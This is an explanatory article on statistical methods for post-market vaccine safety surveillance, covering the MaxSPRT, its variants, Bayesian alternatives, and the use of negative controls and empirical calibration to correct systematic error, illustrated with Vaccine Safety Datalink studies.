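With R = 2, the LLR reaches the lower limit after about 9 expected events, and the analyst clears the vaccine. With R = 1.2, it reaches the upper limit after about 148 expected events, and the analyst signals a harm. Both figures will vary by chance, but the two tests will tend toward opposite conclusions no matter how much data arrives. The LLR for R = 2 falls whenever events run below 1.44 times the expected number, so an analyst testing for a doubled risk will usually clear a vaccine that raises the risk by 40%.

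Davis reports that VSD investigators ran into this problem when they monitored a new combination vaccine for children at one health plan, using R = 1.2 and R = 2. He first writes that the system signaled at R = 2 and found no increased risk at R = 1.2, but his explanation in the next paragraph reverses the two results. Only the second version can be right, because the LLR for R = 2 is positive only when events exceed 1.44 times the expected number, while the LLR for R = 1.2 is positive whenever they exceed 1.10 times. The same data therefore cannot produce a signal at R = 2 and a finding of no increased risk at R = 1.2.

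### The maximized test

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, removed the need to choose R. His maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) compares a relative risk of 1 with any relative risk above 1, and uses whichever value fits the data best. To find that value, take the derivative of the LLR with respect to R, which is c/R − μ, and set it to zero. The result is R = c/μ, the number of events observed divided by the number expected. Putting this back into the formula gives

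LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. For 12 events against 10 expected, the LLR is 10 − 12 + 12 × ln 1.2 = 0.19. This equals 0.019 per expected event, the same as Wald's test gives for the analyst who correctly guessed 1.2.

Since this LLR never goes below zero, it cannot fall to a lower limit that would clear the product. Users instead set in advance an upper limit, usually written T, on the expected number of events, μ. If the LLR reaches the critical value before μ reaches T, they signal. Otherwise surveillance ends without a signal.

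*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) explains how to calculate the critical value exactly. Any critical value implies a deadline for each event. With a critical value of 3.468, one event produces a signal if it occurs before the expected count reaches 0.012. Two events produce a signal if they occur before it reaches 0.14, three before 0.40 and four before 0.75. A computer calculates the chance that a harmless product would meet at least one of these deadlines before the expected count reaches T, and adjusts the critical value until that chance is 5%. For T = 10, the critical value is 3.468.

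By comparison, an analyst who planned to look at the data only once would need an LLR of about 1.35 for a 5% error rate. The sequential threshold of 3.468, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.4% in a single test, is stricter because the analyst can look at any time.

### One surveillance run, week by week

In the 2010–11 flu season, the VSD monitored children aged 6 to 59 months for febrile seizures (seizures brought on by fever) after their first dose of flu vaccine. Li, Stewart and Rose published the weekly figures from their reanalysis in *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential Analysis in Post-licensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance*. They used a critical value of 3.468, which corresponds to T = 10.

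| Week | Cumulative doses | Seizures observed | Seizures expected | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,808 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 8 | 7,729 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 17,822 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 35,663 | 3 | 1.65 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 54,904 | 7 | 2.54 | 2.63 |
| 12 | 72,542 | 9 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| 13 | 88,592 | 15 | 4.10 | 8.54 (signal) |
| 27 | 190,705 | 26 | 8.85 | 10.87 |

The LLR fell in week 10 even though a third seizure had occurred, because the expected count had nearly doubled. In week 12 it was just below the critical value of 3.468, and one more seizure would have raised it to 4.26. Six seizures occurred in week 13, when about 0.7 were expected. The LLR for that week is 4.10 − 15 + 15 × ln(15 / 4.10) = 8.54, well above the critical value.

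At the time of the signal, the children had had 3.7 times the expected number of seizures. By week 27 the figure was 2.9. Such drops are normal because a signal is more likely when chance has added a few cases to the real excess, so the estimate at that moment tends to be too high. Decisions about how to respond to a signal should allow for this.

### How many events to require

Under the original rule, a single seizure among roughly the first 230 children would have set off an alarm, because the expected count was then below 0.012. Few people would suspend a vaccine over one seizure. VSD users sometimes informally required two or three events before an alarm, but they kept the same critical value. This left part of the 5% allowance for false alarms unused, because some of those alarms could no longer happen.

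Kulldorff and Silva recalculated the critical values to keep the total chance of a false signal at 5%. For T = 10, the critical value is 3.47 with no minimum number of events before a signal, 3.06 with a minimum of three, and 2.92 with a minimum of four. Analysts can no longer detect very early signals, but the threshold is lower later.

Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring a minimum number of events before a signal improves both power and speed in many cases. With T = 20 and a true relative risk of 2, a minimum of three events raises the power from 92.1% to 93.6%, and the average signal comes after 6.6 expected events instead of 7.0. Requiring too many events delays the signal when the risk is high. With a fourfold risk, the average signal comes after 1.4 expected events if the minimum is three, but after 2.5 if it is ten. They suggest a minimum of four as a general rule.

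In the flu vaccine run, that rule would have produced a signal a week earlier, in week 12, when there were nine seizures and the LLR of 3.22 was above 2.92. Another 16,050 children had received the vaccine by the time the original test signaled.

### Matched controls and uncertain background rates

The Poisson version treats the expected count as a known number. The binomial version does without one by comparing the vaccinated group directly with controls. These may be similar people who did not get the vaccine, or the same people during a period when the vaccine should have no effect, which is called a self-controlled design. If the two groups contribute equal amounts of time, a harmless vaccine gives each event a 50% chance of falling in the vaccinated group. If the risk window is 7 days and the comparison period in the same person is 14 days, the chance is one third. With n events in total,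 k of them in the exposed group, and p the chance for a harmless product, the statistic is

LLR = k × ln[k / (np)] + (n − k) × ln[(n − k) / (n(1 − p))]

where a term with a count of zero drops out.

In *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (2007), Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues used both versions of the MaxSPRT to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. For facial paralysis, they matched each vaccinated adolescent with one who had attended a routine checkup without getting the vaccine. The critical value for the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) was 2.89. By week 14 there had been three cases in the vaccinated group and none among the controls, for an LLR of 2.08. In week 16 a control developed facial paralysis, and the LLR fell to 0.52. By week 44 there were four cases in each group and the LLR was zero.

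If the first four cases had all been in the vaccinated group, the LLR would have been 2.77, still too low. A harmless vaccine would produce that pattern 6.25% of the time, so no test with a 5% error rate could signal on it. A signal required at least five cases, all in the vaccinated group. The Poisson version can signal sooner. For thrombocytopenia, a shortage of platelets, Lieu and colleagues expected only 0.083 cases by week 12. One case occurred, for an LLR of 1.58, and a second would have raised it to 4.45, above the critical value of 2.86.

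The Poisson version therefore detects rare events faster, but it assumes that past rates still hold. The binomial version is slower but controls for changes that affect both groups, such as a new way of coding a diagnosis. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near real-time surveillance systems and found that 44% used the Poisson version and 24% the binomial.

A third version deals with background rates that come from too few cases. If the historical data contain only ten cases, the true rate could easily be 50% higher than the estimate. The conditional MaxSPRT, which Samiullah, Buttery and colleagues describe in *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety*, counts the events in both the historical and the current data, and treats the amount of observation time needed to collect them as the random quantity. With h historical events, the statistic becomes

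LLR = h × ln[(h + μ) / (h + c)] + c × ln[(c/μ) × (h + μ) / (h + c)]

If the expected count of 4.10 seizures in week 13 had been based on only ten historical seizures, the LLR would have been 5.1 instead of 8.5. With 1,000 historical seizures, it would still have been 8.5. The conditional version has its own critical values, so 5.1 cannot be compared with 3.468.

None of these versions accounts for differences in a vaccine's effect between groups, such as boys and girls. *Maximized sequential probability ratio test regression* (Silva, Montalban and de Oliveira, 2025) extends the method to such differences.

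### Continuous and group testing

A continuous test allows a signal after any event. A group sequential test, common in clinical trials, allows a few looks at planned times, such as after every 50,000 doses. With fewer looks, the threshold can be lower for the same overall false-positive rate. The Pocock design uses the same threshold at each look, while the O'Brien–Fleming design starts with a very high threshold and lowers it, so that only an extreme result will stop a trial early.

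After approval, people outside the surveillance system continue to take the product while analysts wait, whereas in a clinical trial waiting affects only the participants. Kulldorff and Silva calculated that, with T = 20, delaying the first test until after ten expected events raises the power to detect a doubled risk from 92% to 97%, but the average signal comes after 10.8 expected events instead of 7.0. With a fourfold risk, it comes after 10 instead of 1.4. A longer surveillance period would increase the power without this delay, so they advise against deliberately delaying the first test. *Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* likewise recommends obtaining data as often as possible.

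Analysts often use the continuous test on data that arrive in batches. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* treats monthly tests as continuous, for example. A critical value that assumes a look after every event is higher than it needs to be when there are fewer looks. In simulations by Li and colleagues with ten looks, the MaxSPRT raised false alarms less than 2% of the time, although they had set the rate at 5%.

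Revised data cause a different problem. Sequential methods assume the data from earlier tests stay the same, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the anchoring assumption. But some VSD sites learn of hospital diagnoses from insurance claims, which can arrive months late, so last month's count may change after analysts have tested it.

### False alarms, power and time to signal

The choice of T affects the critical value only slightly but has a large effect on power. Kulldorff and Silva give these exact figures for the Poisson version with a 5% type 1 error and no minimum number of events:

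| T (expected events at the end) | Critical value | Power if risk is 1.5 times normal | Power if risk is doubled | Power if risk is tripled | Average expected events at signal, doubled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.30 | 19% | 45% | 88% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.47 | 28% | 69% | 99% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 45% | 92% | over 99.9% | 7.0 |
| 50 | 3.82 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.3 |

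The last column covers only the runs that end in a signal. Its value is low for T = 5 because more than half of the runs never signal, and those that do must signal early. Increasing T from 20 to 100 lets analysts find a 50% increase in risk almost every time, and it delays the signal for a doubled risk by only 2.3 expected events. The main drawback is that surveillance of a harmless product takes longer to end, which adds little expense once the system is running.

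Li and colleagues object that users choose T somewhat arbitrarily. In one flu vaccine study, the investigators set it 20% above the highest number of events seen in previous years. The table suggests that the choice of T has little effect on the threshold, but a T that is too low can make the test nearly useless for detecting modest risks. Newer methods called anytime-valid tests do not need a planned end.

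Rare events are hard to study with any of these designs. Lieu and colleagues monitored Guillain-Barré syndrome after the meningococcal vaccine with T = 1, a limit that gives an 18.5% chance of detecting a doubled risk and a 57% chance of detecting a fourfold risk. After 119,972 doses they expected 0.18 cases and saw none. Reaching 20 expected cases would give a 92% chance of detecting a doubled risk, but at that rate it would take more than 13 million doses, and they planned to stop at 230,000. They estimate that the system can detect events with rates between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000.

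Delay also leads to harm outside the system. In 2007 the VSD covered about 1.7% of US children under six. If a vaccine doubles the risk of an illness and the signal comes after 9.3 expected cases, the vaccine has by then caused about 9.3 extra cases among VSD members. If children elsewhere received the vaccine at the same pace, it has caused about 550 extra cases across the country.

The 5% error rate applies to each outcome separately. Lieu and colleagues monitored four outcomes, so the chance of at least one false alarm for a harmless vaccine was about 18.5%, if the outcomes were independent. Monitoring 20 harmless vaccines this way would produce an average of four false alarms, even if every background rate were correct.

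There is some evidence that the method also works for drugs. In *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Brown and colleagues ran the MaxSPRT on six years of records from about 8 million insured Americans. The test detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for two allergy drugs included as harmless comparisons.

### What Bayesian methods change

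A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior probability distribution for the relative risk and updates it as data arrive. Li and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which makes the update simple. Its two parameters, α and β, act like earlier counts of observed and expected events. If c events occur when μ were expected, the parameters become α + c and β + μ. The halves added in the information component, the measure that shrinks reporting ratios, work the same way.

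An alternative to the MaxSPRT signals when the 95% interval for the relative risk lies entirely above 1. In the flu vaccine data, it signaled in week 11, with an interval from 1.04 to 3.83, two weeks and about 33,700 doses before the MaxSPRT.

An analyst using the Bayesian method does not need to set T or plan a schedule, and can continue testing after a signal. With the MaxSPRT, the 5% error allowance is used up once the LLR reaches the critical value, so later tests have no defined error rate, although in practice surveillance usually continues. The Bayesian method also gives a range for the relative risk at every look, which the MaxSPRT usually does not.

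Much of the extra speed, however, comes from accepting more false alarms. Li and colleagues simulated ten looks at 50,000 doses each, for an event that occurs 12.7 times per 1,000 person-years:

| Method | False alarms, harmless vaccine | Harms missed, relative risk 1.2 | Harms missed, relative risk 1.5 | Average look at signal, relative risk 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSPRT | 0.8% | 62% | 0.3% | 3.4 |
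| Bayesian, 95% interval | 9.1% | 26% | 0.1% | 2.2 |

The Bayesian method's 9.1% false-alarm rate is about what ten uncorrected tests would produce. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, as a two-sided 5% test does, and ten looks at such a test raise a false alarm 19% of the time, about half of them in the direction of harm. With a stricter 97.5% interval, false alarms fell to about 3% and the share of harms missed at a relative risk of 1.2 rose to 39%. The MaxSPRT missed more, 62%, but its false-alarm rate was only 0.8% because its critical value assumed continuous testing. A fair comparison would give both methods the same false-alarm rate.

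Bayesians reply that a probability calculated from the prior and the data does not depend on how often anyone looked. This is correct if the prior describes the vaccines under surveillance well. Li and colleagues say their prior favors no elevated risk because its most likely value is 1. But it is a gamma distribution with a long upper tail, and with their main settings (α = 2.618 and β = 1.618), about 69% of the probability lies above 1 before any data arrive. If most new vaccines do not raise the risk of the outcomes analysts monitor, this prior is too pessimistic, and more of the signals will be false than the stated probabilities suggest.

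Li and colleagues also argue that missing a rare and serious harm is as bad as a false alarm, and that the conventional 5% limit on type 1 error gives too much weight to avoiding false alarms. That is a reasonable position for an agency that can quickly check a signal against medical charts. Their argument supports accepting a higher type 1 error, which users of the MaxSPRT can do by lowering the critical value.

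*Bayesian safety surveillance with adaptive bias correction*, by Bu, Schuemie and colleagues, compares the MaxSPRT with a Bayesian method on six US databases with records of more than 360 million patients. The Bayesian method signals when the probability that a vaccine raises the risk passes a threshold such as 95%. With a target of 5%, the MaxSPRT's actual type 1 error was about 27%, and the Bayesian method's was about 5%. The MaxSPRT corrects for repeated testing, but its critical value is valid only if the expected count is right, and in these databases it often was not. Bu and colleagues estimated the size of this bias from outcomes that the vaccines are not known to cause, and corrected for it.

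## Expected counts, comparators and systematic error

An error in the expected number of events can make the MaxSPRT signal for a harmless product. If the expected number is a third too low, a harmless vaccine will seem to raise the risk by 50%, and Kulldorff and Silva's figures for the power to detect a 50% increase become false-alarm rates. The test would signal in 28% of surveillance runs that end at 10 expected events, and in 98% of runs that end at 100.

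The expected number comes from a comparator. Analysts can use the rate of the event in earlier years, the rate among unvaccinated people in the same period, or the rate among the vaccinated people themselves at other times.

### Rates from earlier years

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* (Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic flu vaccine and bruised toes, which nobody believes the vaccine causes. In a large US database of electronic health records, the rate of bruised toe diagnoses from September 2008 to May 2009 was 0.29 per 1,000 patient-years. The database contained 156,467 H1N1 vaccinations from September 2009 to May 2010. A 28-day risk window after each one adds up to about 12,000 patient-years, so the expected number of diagnoses was about 3.4, but the actual number was 14. The log-likelihood ratio was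 9.12, above the critical value of 1.73, so the MaxSPRT signaled.

Vaccinated people most likely had more bruised toes on record than the historical rate predicted because they see doctors more often. Another 116 of them had a bruised toe recorded during the nine-month study period but outside the 28 days after vaccination. If most vaccinated people were in the database throughout, that is roughly 1.2 per 1,000 patient-years, about the same as the rate in those 28 days and four times the historical rate. The historical rate also covered registered patients who seldom visited a doctor, so their bruised toes were never recorded.

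Expected counts also depend on age and sex. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) report in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* that Bell's palsy (a paralysis of the face) is four times as common in people over 65 as in children in the United Kingdom. Analysts can adjust for age and sex. They can also count historical events only in the 28 days after a clinic visit, so that the historical group, like the vaccinated group, consists of people who have recently seen a doctor.

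Seasons cause a different error. Suppose an illness strikes 3 people in 100,000 each month in winter and 1 in 100,000 each month in summer. An analyst who used the yearly average of 2 would expect a third too few cases after a vaccine given in winter. Using rates from the same months of the previous year mostly solves this, but doesn't correct for later changes in how hospitals code the diagnosis. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues therefore tested a filter that drops any outcome whose overall rate has changed by more than 50%. The COVID-19 pandemic made past rates even less reliable for comparison, because people visited doctors less and masks and distancing reduced other infections, as Lai, Arshad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data*.

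A comparison with historical rates can also miss a harm. In the 2014–15 flu season, a self-controlled analysis detected an increase in seizures after vaccination, but a historical comparison did not. The earlier year's vaccine may also have caused seizures, which would have raised the historical rate.

### Unvaccinated people in the same period

A concurrent comparison group goes through the same season and is recorded under the same coding rules as the vaccinated group, but its members may be healthier or sicker. Doctors often vaccinate the chronically ill first, which makes a vaccine look more dangerous than it is. Healthier people may be more likely to get a yearly flu shot, which makes the shot look safer than it is. Some people in the unvaccinated group may also have been vaccinated somewhere that doesn't share its records, and this pushes the estimate toward no effect.

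Unvaccinated people have no vaccination date, so the analyst has to choose when their 28 days start. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues found that this choice could reverse the direction of the bias. Vaccines tended to look too safe when the count started at a clinic visit, probably because many people who visit a clinic are ill. Starting from a random day tended to make vaccines look too dangerous, possibly because most people on a random day are well or out of contact with the health system.

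The researchers also tried to correct the comparison with propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person gets the vaccine, given everything in their record. Comparing people with similar scores should remove the recorded differences between the groups. Some bias remained, which suggests that important differences are missing from the records.

### The same person at other times

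The self-controlled case series compares each person's risk window with the rest of that person's own time in the study. Frailty, or a habit of seeing a doctor about every bruise, affects both periods equally and so cancels out. For bruised toes, the same records that had produced a strong false signal now showed no signal, with a self-controlled rate ratio of 1.07 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.81) and an LLR of 0.03.

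The design cannot remove differences that change over time, such as seasons, though analysts can adjust for those. People also tend to postpone vaccination after a serious illness, so the weeks before a vaccination are unusually healthy and the weeks after it look worse by comparison. Analysts usually drop the 30 days before vaccination for this reason. The design also works poorly for illnesses that develop slowly and never clearly end.

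Drugs raise a further problem because people often start taking them when they are unwell. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* used the design to study whether certain antibiotics cause tears in the body's main artery. It estimated the remaining error by running the same analysis on 38 drugs with no known link to such tears.

### Why more data does not help

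Chance error shrinks as data accumulate, but systematic error, which comes from the comparison itself, does not. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by simulating a product that has no effect. Each simulated person has some level of a hidden trait, such as frailty. Someone with an average level has a 30% chance of exposure to the product and a 3% chance of the illness. For someone one standard deviation above average, the chances are 40% and 4%.

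About 3.33% of exposed people will get the illness, and about 2.86% of unexposed people, because frail people are more common in the exposed group. The estimated relative risk therefore settles at 1.17. These are typical results from such a study at different sizes:

| People in the study | Estimated relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.17 | 0.92–1.48 |
| 100,000 | 1.17 | 1.08–1.26 |
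| 1,000,000 | 1.17 | 1.14–1.19 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.17 | 1.16–1.18 |

The true value is 1. Only the smallest study's interval includes it, and the largest study has a very narrow interval around a wrong value.

*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a large cohort study of real records, included 22 outcomes that stress should not affect. The typical bias was only about 6% in either direction, but 10 of the 22 outcomes passed a significance threshold of 0.00625, when chance alone would produce an average of about 0.14 such outcomes. After correction for the bias, none of the 22 passed, and neither did any of the eight skin diseases being studied.

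### Negative controls and empirical calibration

Those 22 outcomes are negative controls, which are outcomes that the product is believed not to cause. Since their true relative risk is 1, any consistent departure from 1 is a measurement of systematic error. Schuemie and other researchers proposed a way to use them to correct statistical tests, called empirical calibration, in *Interpreting observational studies* (2014). For a new vaccine and a suspected harm, it works as follows:

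1. The analyst chooses a set of negative controls, typically 50 to 100.
2. The analyst runs the same study on each control, with the same database, comparator and risk window. Each run gives a rate ratio and a standard error. The calculations use the natural logarithm of the rate ratio, which is 0 when there is no effect.
3. Software fits a normal distribution to the systematic error, with mean m and standard deviation σ. It allows for the standard error of each control, so that it does not mistake chance variation for bias. If chance explains all the variation, m and σ are both 0.
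4. The analyst tests the suspected harm against this distribution instead of against zero.

If x is the logarithm of the new rate ratio and s is its standard error, the calibrated test is

z = (x − m) / √(σ² + s²)

p = 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues print the p-value as Φ(z), but that is the probability of a lower estimate, and a test for excess harm needs the probability of a higher one.) An ordinary test is the special case in which m and σ are both 0, so anyone who runs one is assuming that the study has no bias.

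For example, let m = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, as in one of Schuemie, Bu and colleagues' simulations. Suppose the new rate ratio is 1.6, so x = 0.47, with a standard error of 0.15. The ordinary test gives z = 0.47 / 0.15 = 3.13 and a p-value of about 0.001. The calibrated test gives z = 0.27 / 0.25 = 1.08 and a p-value of 0.14. A rate ratio of 1.6 would be strong evidence from an unbiased study, but this study fairly often produces a ratio that high for harmless products.

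The MaxSPRT needs a different adjustment because it uses a critical value instead of a p-value. Analysts simulate many surveillance runs for a harmless vaccine. At each look in a run, they draw a bias from the fitted distribution, raise or lower the true event rate by that amount, and draw a number of events. They set the critical value so that the LLR exceeds it in only 5% of the runs. They repeat the calculation at every look because new data also improve the estimate of the bias.

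### The H1N1 study

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues tested the combination on H1N1 vaccinations from September 2009 to May 2010, using the health-record database from the toe example. Software selected candidate outcomes about as common and as serious as typical suspected vaccine harms, and clinical experts narrowed these to 93 negative controls, including bruised toes and hepatitis C.

The investigators analyzed the accumulated data at the end of each of the nine months, using two designs and a target type 1 error of 5%. The historical comparison used the same months of the previous year, adjusted for age and sex, and counted events in the 28 days after a random clinic visit. The self-controlled design adjusted for age and season and left out the 30 days before vaccination. To avoid correcting an outcome with its own data, they calibrated each control using only the other controls. The table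 shows the share of negative controls that produced a false signal.

| Adjustment | Historical comparison | Self-controlled design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| MaxSPRT and calibration | 5.4% | 4.3% |

If the percentages are shares of all 93 outcomes, the historical comparison raised 26 false signals with neither the MaxSPRT nor calibration. The MaxSPRT alone reduced them to 17, calibration alone to 10, and the two together to 5. Systematic error was therefore a bigger problem than repeated testing, even though this version of the historical comparison already included the usual adjustments. The differences in the self-controlled column are at most three outcomes and could easily be due to chance.

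The study covers one vaccine in one database, and by the end of the historical analysis the average outcome had only 8.5 events. With more events, the uncalibrated false-alarm rate would probably have been higher, as the simulation illustrates. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues say that without the controls they would not have known how little bias the self-controlled design had or guessed how much the historical one had.

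### Historical rates in four databases

Li, Lai and colleagues tested historical comparisons more widely, on four large US databases and four groups of vaccines: H1N1, seasonal flu, shingles and human papillomavirus (HPV). Depending on the vaccine, the database and the adjustments, the comparisons wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of the negative controls as harms. Unadjusted comparisons flagged all of them for both kinds of flu vaccine in the health-record database.

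Adjusting for age and sex helped in some cases, but 12 of 13 such analyses still flagged at least 40% of the controls. Starting the historical count at a clinic visit reduced the false-alarm rate for the H1N1 vaccine from 100% to 50% in the health-record database but raised it from 50% to 80% in a database of commercial insurance claims. Using both adjustments together lowered the false-alarm rate for the HPV vaccine in the commercial database from 70% to 30%.

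To measure missed harms, the investigators added simulated cases to the negative controls, so that the true risk was 1.5, 2 or 4 times normal. The historical comparisons missed at most 20% of these simulated harms. They also ranked outcomes fairly well. In a random pair of one simulated harm and one negative control, the harm had the higher estimate at least 80% of the time. Ranking outcomes by estimated risk could therefore help investigators decide what to check first, even where the 5% threshold was no longer reliable.

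### Missed harms after calibration

Calibration brought the false-alarm rate down to about 5% in these databases, but it increased the number of missed harms in every scenario. The worked example, with m = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, shows why. A calibrated test at the 5% level cannot signal unless the estimated rate ratio is above 1.70, even if the database is infinitely large. If the bias for each new outcome comes from the same distribution, the test would detect about 97% of harms that double the risk, 65% of those that raise it by half, and only 23% of those that raise it by a fifth. A less biased comparator would improve these figures, but more records would not.

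Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues compared 25 versions of the main designs in the same four databases. They had planned to measure how many months each version took to detect 80% of the simulated harms after calibration. Almost none reached 80% within the study period, so they lowered the target to 50%. In most scenarios the self-controlled case series was fastest, and it was also the best at detecting small effects. The historical comparison was fastest for a fourfold risk, because its bias is small relative to an effect of that size. The researchers conclude that regulators may have to accept more false alarms to detect weaker harms. Calibration lets regulators choose the false-alarm rate, for example 10% instead of 5%, whereas the rate of an uncalibrated test is unknown.

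These results probably understate the number of missed harms. The simulated cases are built to have the same bias as the negative controls, but the bias for real harms may be different. For instance, the study will underestimate a real harm that begins after the 28-day window closes.

### Whether a suspected harm is biased like the controls

Calibration assumes that the systematic error for the new outcome comes from the same distribution as the errors for the controls. Controls such as bruised toes and hepatitis C have different causes from Guillain-Barré syndrome, and nobody can check directly whether the bias is similar, because that would require knowing the true effect on Guillain-Barré syndrome.

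Schuemie, Bu and colleagues call the assumption "a leap of faith" but argue that it is a smaller leap than assuming with certainty that there is no bias, which is the usual practice. They say that experts are poor at guessing the size of a bias and tend to underestimate it, particularly in studies they designed themselves. They make the assumption more plausible by using many controls and by studying the same vaccine in all of them. They also point out that in earlier tests, the errors of most controls successfully predicted the error of the control left out. (Schuemie was working for Janssen, part of the vaccine maker Johnson & Johnson, and the FDA funded the study.)

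The argument about certainty is strong against doing nothing. The evidence from leaving out one control at a time is weaker, because it shows only that the controls resemble one another. A suspected harm differs from all of them because people already suspect it, and Lai and colleagues describe how publicity about a possible harm leads doctors to diagnose it more often in vaccinated people. After news reports about myocarditis, for example, doctors may order heart tests for recently vaccinated patients with chest pain, but they would not look harder for control outcomes such as bruised toes. The controls would not reveal this bias, so calibration would not remove it. A self-controlled design would not remove it either, because doctors would be more alert in the weeks after vaccination than at other times.

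Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, simulated calibration with negative controls that did or did not share the study's bias. They gave 50,000 simulated patients a hidden trait that affected both treatment and outcome, and repeated the study 500 times. Only 31% of the uncalibrated 95% intervals contained the true effect. When the trait also affected the negative controls, calibration raised this to between 79% and 91%, mostly by making the intervals four to five times wider. It rose only to 36% when the trait did not affect the controls, because they showed no bias and the intervals therefore stayed narrow.

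Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen emphasize in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that empirical calibration is valid only if the bias follows a normal distribution and the analyst can estimate its mean and variance correctly.

Other epidemiologists require a negative control to have the same sources of bias as the outcome under study, a stricter rule that Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them*. Researchers who follow it choose one or a few controls carefully instead of collecting 50 or more. The case for each control is then easier to examine, but good controls are hard to find, and no one can verify that the biases match. Bots and colleagues recommend comparing calibrated and uncalibrated results to judge which are more reliable. They also cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls,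 only 4.3% of which explained why the control and the variable of interest should have the same bias.

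## The Vaccine Safety Datalink's record of true and false signals

Negative controls measure how often a method raises false alarms for products that researchers already believe are harmless. In live surveillance, nobody knows in advance whether a product is harmful, so analysts have to investigate each signal. The VSD has done this since 2005 through its weekly rapid cycle analysis, and its researchers have published their findings.

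### How the weekly analysis works

Each health system in the VSD keeps its own patient records. A coordinating center sends all of them the same program, which extracts a file every week. According to Davis, the file holds only 5 to 10 variables, such as the number of people vaccinated that week and the number with a particular diagnosis, broken down by age and sex. Researchers often wanted more detail, but the team resisted because larger files would have taken more of the programmers' time and slowed the weekly cycle. The VSD covers more than 12 million people, according to the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene (2026).

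Investigators choose the outcomes before surveillance begins. For Menactra, the meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, Lieu and colleagues looked for outcomes that were serious, clearly defined, plausible as effects of a vaccine, and already the subject of spontaneous reports. Seizures have fairly clear diagnostic criteria, but dizziness does not, and pilot work suggested that vague outcomes would cause false signals. Because the outcomes must already have been reported, the weekly test will not discover a harm that nobody has suspected. The list for COVID-19 vaccines was longer. According to a 2023 presentation to HCSRN, a network of research centers in health systems, it included ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain, because of concerns about COVID-19 itself.

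A diagnosis can take weeks to reach the VSD's files. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer employees, describe two ways to handle this delay. Analysts can wait until at least 90% of the records are in, and some VSD studies have waited 12 weeks. That was too slow for COVID-19 vaccines, so researchers used past delays to adjust the number of cases they expected. If 60% of diagnoses usually arrive within a month, they would expect to have seen only 60% of last month's cases unrelated to vaccination.

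The threshold for a signal has also changed. The Menactra study used the MaxSPRT with critical values between 2.77 and 3.42. For vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in 2023–24, a signal required at least two events in the risk window and a one-sided p-value below 0.014, according to the Marshfield Clinic Research Institute (2024). Since 2020 the VSD has mostly compared vaccinated people with each other. According to the CDC, people vaccinated a little earlier, whose risk window has closed, resemble those still in the window more closely than unvaccinated people or past patients do. A harm that lasts beyond the risk window would be harder to detect with this design because it would also raise the rate in the comparison group.

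### The first ten signals

The best-known summary of the results is *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011), an audit of the first three years. The VSD then covered 9.2 million people in eight health care organizations. It monitored five vaccines for 5 to 7 outcomes each, and ten signals appeared. One reflected a real harm and led to a change in national vaccination policy. The investigators concluded that the other nine were spurious.

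Lieu (2010), in *Data Needs for Signal Refinement*, counts 30 vaccine-outcome pairs among the five vaccines and describes how the team investigated the signals. The first steps need no new data. Analysts check the observed and expected counts, then the programs that produced them. Three false signals came from the expected counts:

- Allergic reactions after MMRV, a vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). The background rate came from 2000–06, but doctors had recorded somewhat more reactions in the later years. With the rate from 2005–06, the signal disappeared.
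- Thrombocytopenia, also after MMRV. The background rate covered all periods of childhood, but another study had found that the rate in one-year-olds after the older MMR vaccine (measles, mumps and rubella) was twice as high. The signal disappeared when the team used that rate.
- Allergic reactions after the HPV vaccine. The historical data contained few cases, so the team switched to the conditional MaxSPRT, and the signal disappeared.

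The team next breaks the cases down by age, sex and site. A signal for ataxia, a loss of coordination, after MMRV came mainly from one site, which had three times the expected number of cases. Medical charts from that site showed that 20 of 21 cases had the wrong diagnosis code. The team couldn't correct the error in the data, so it excluded the site, and the signal disappeared.

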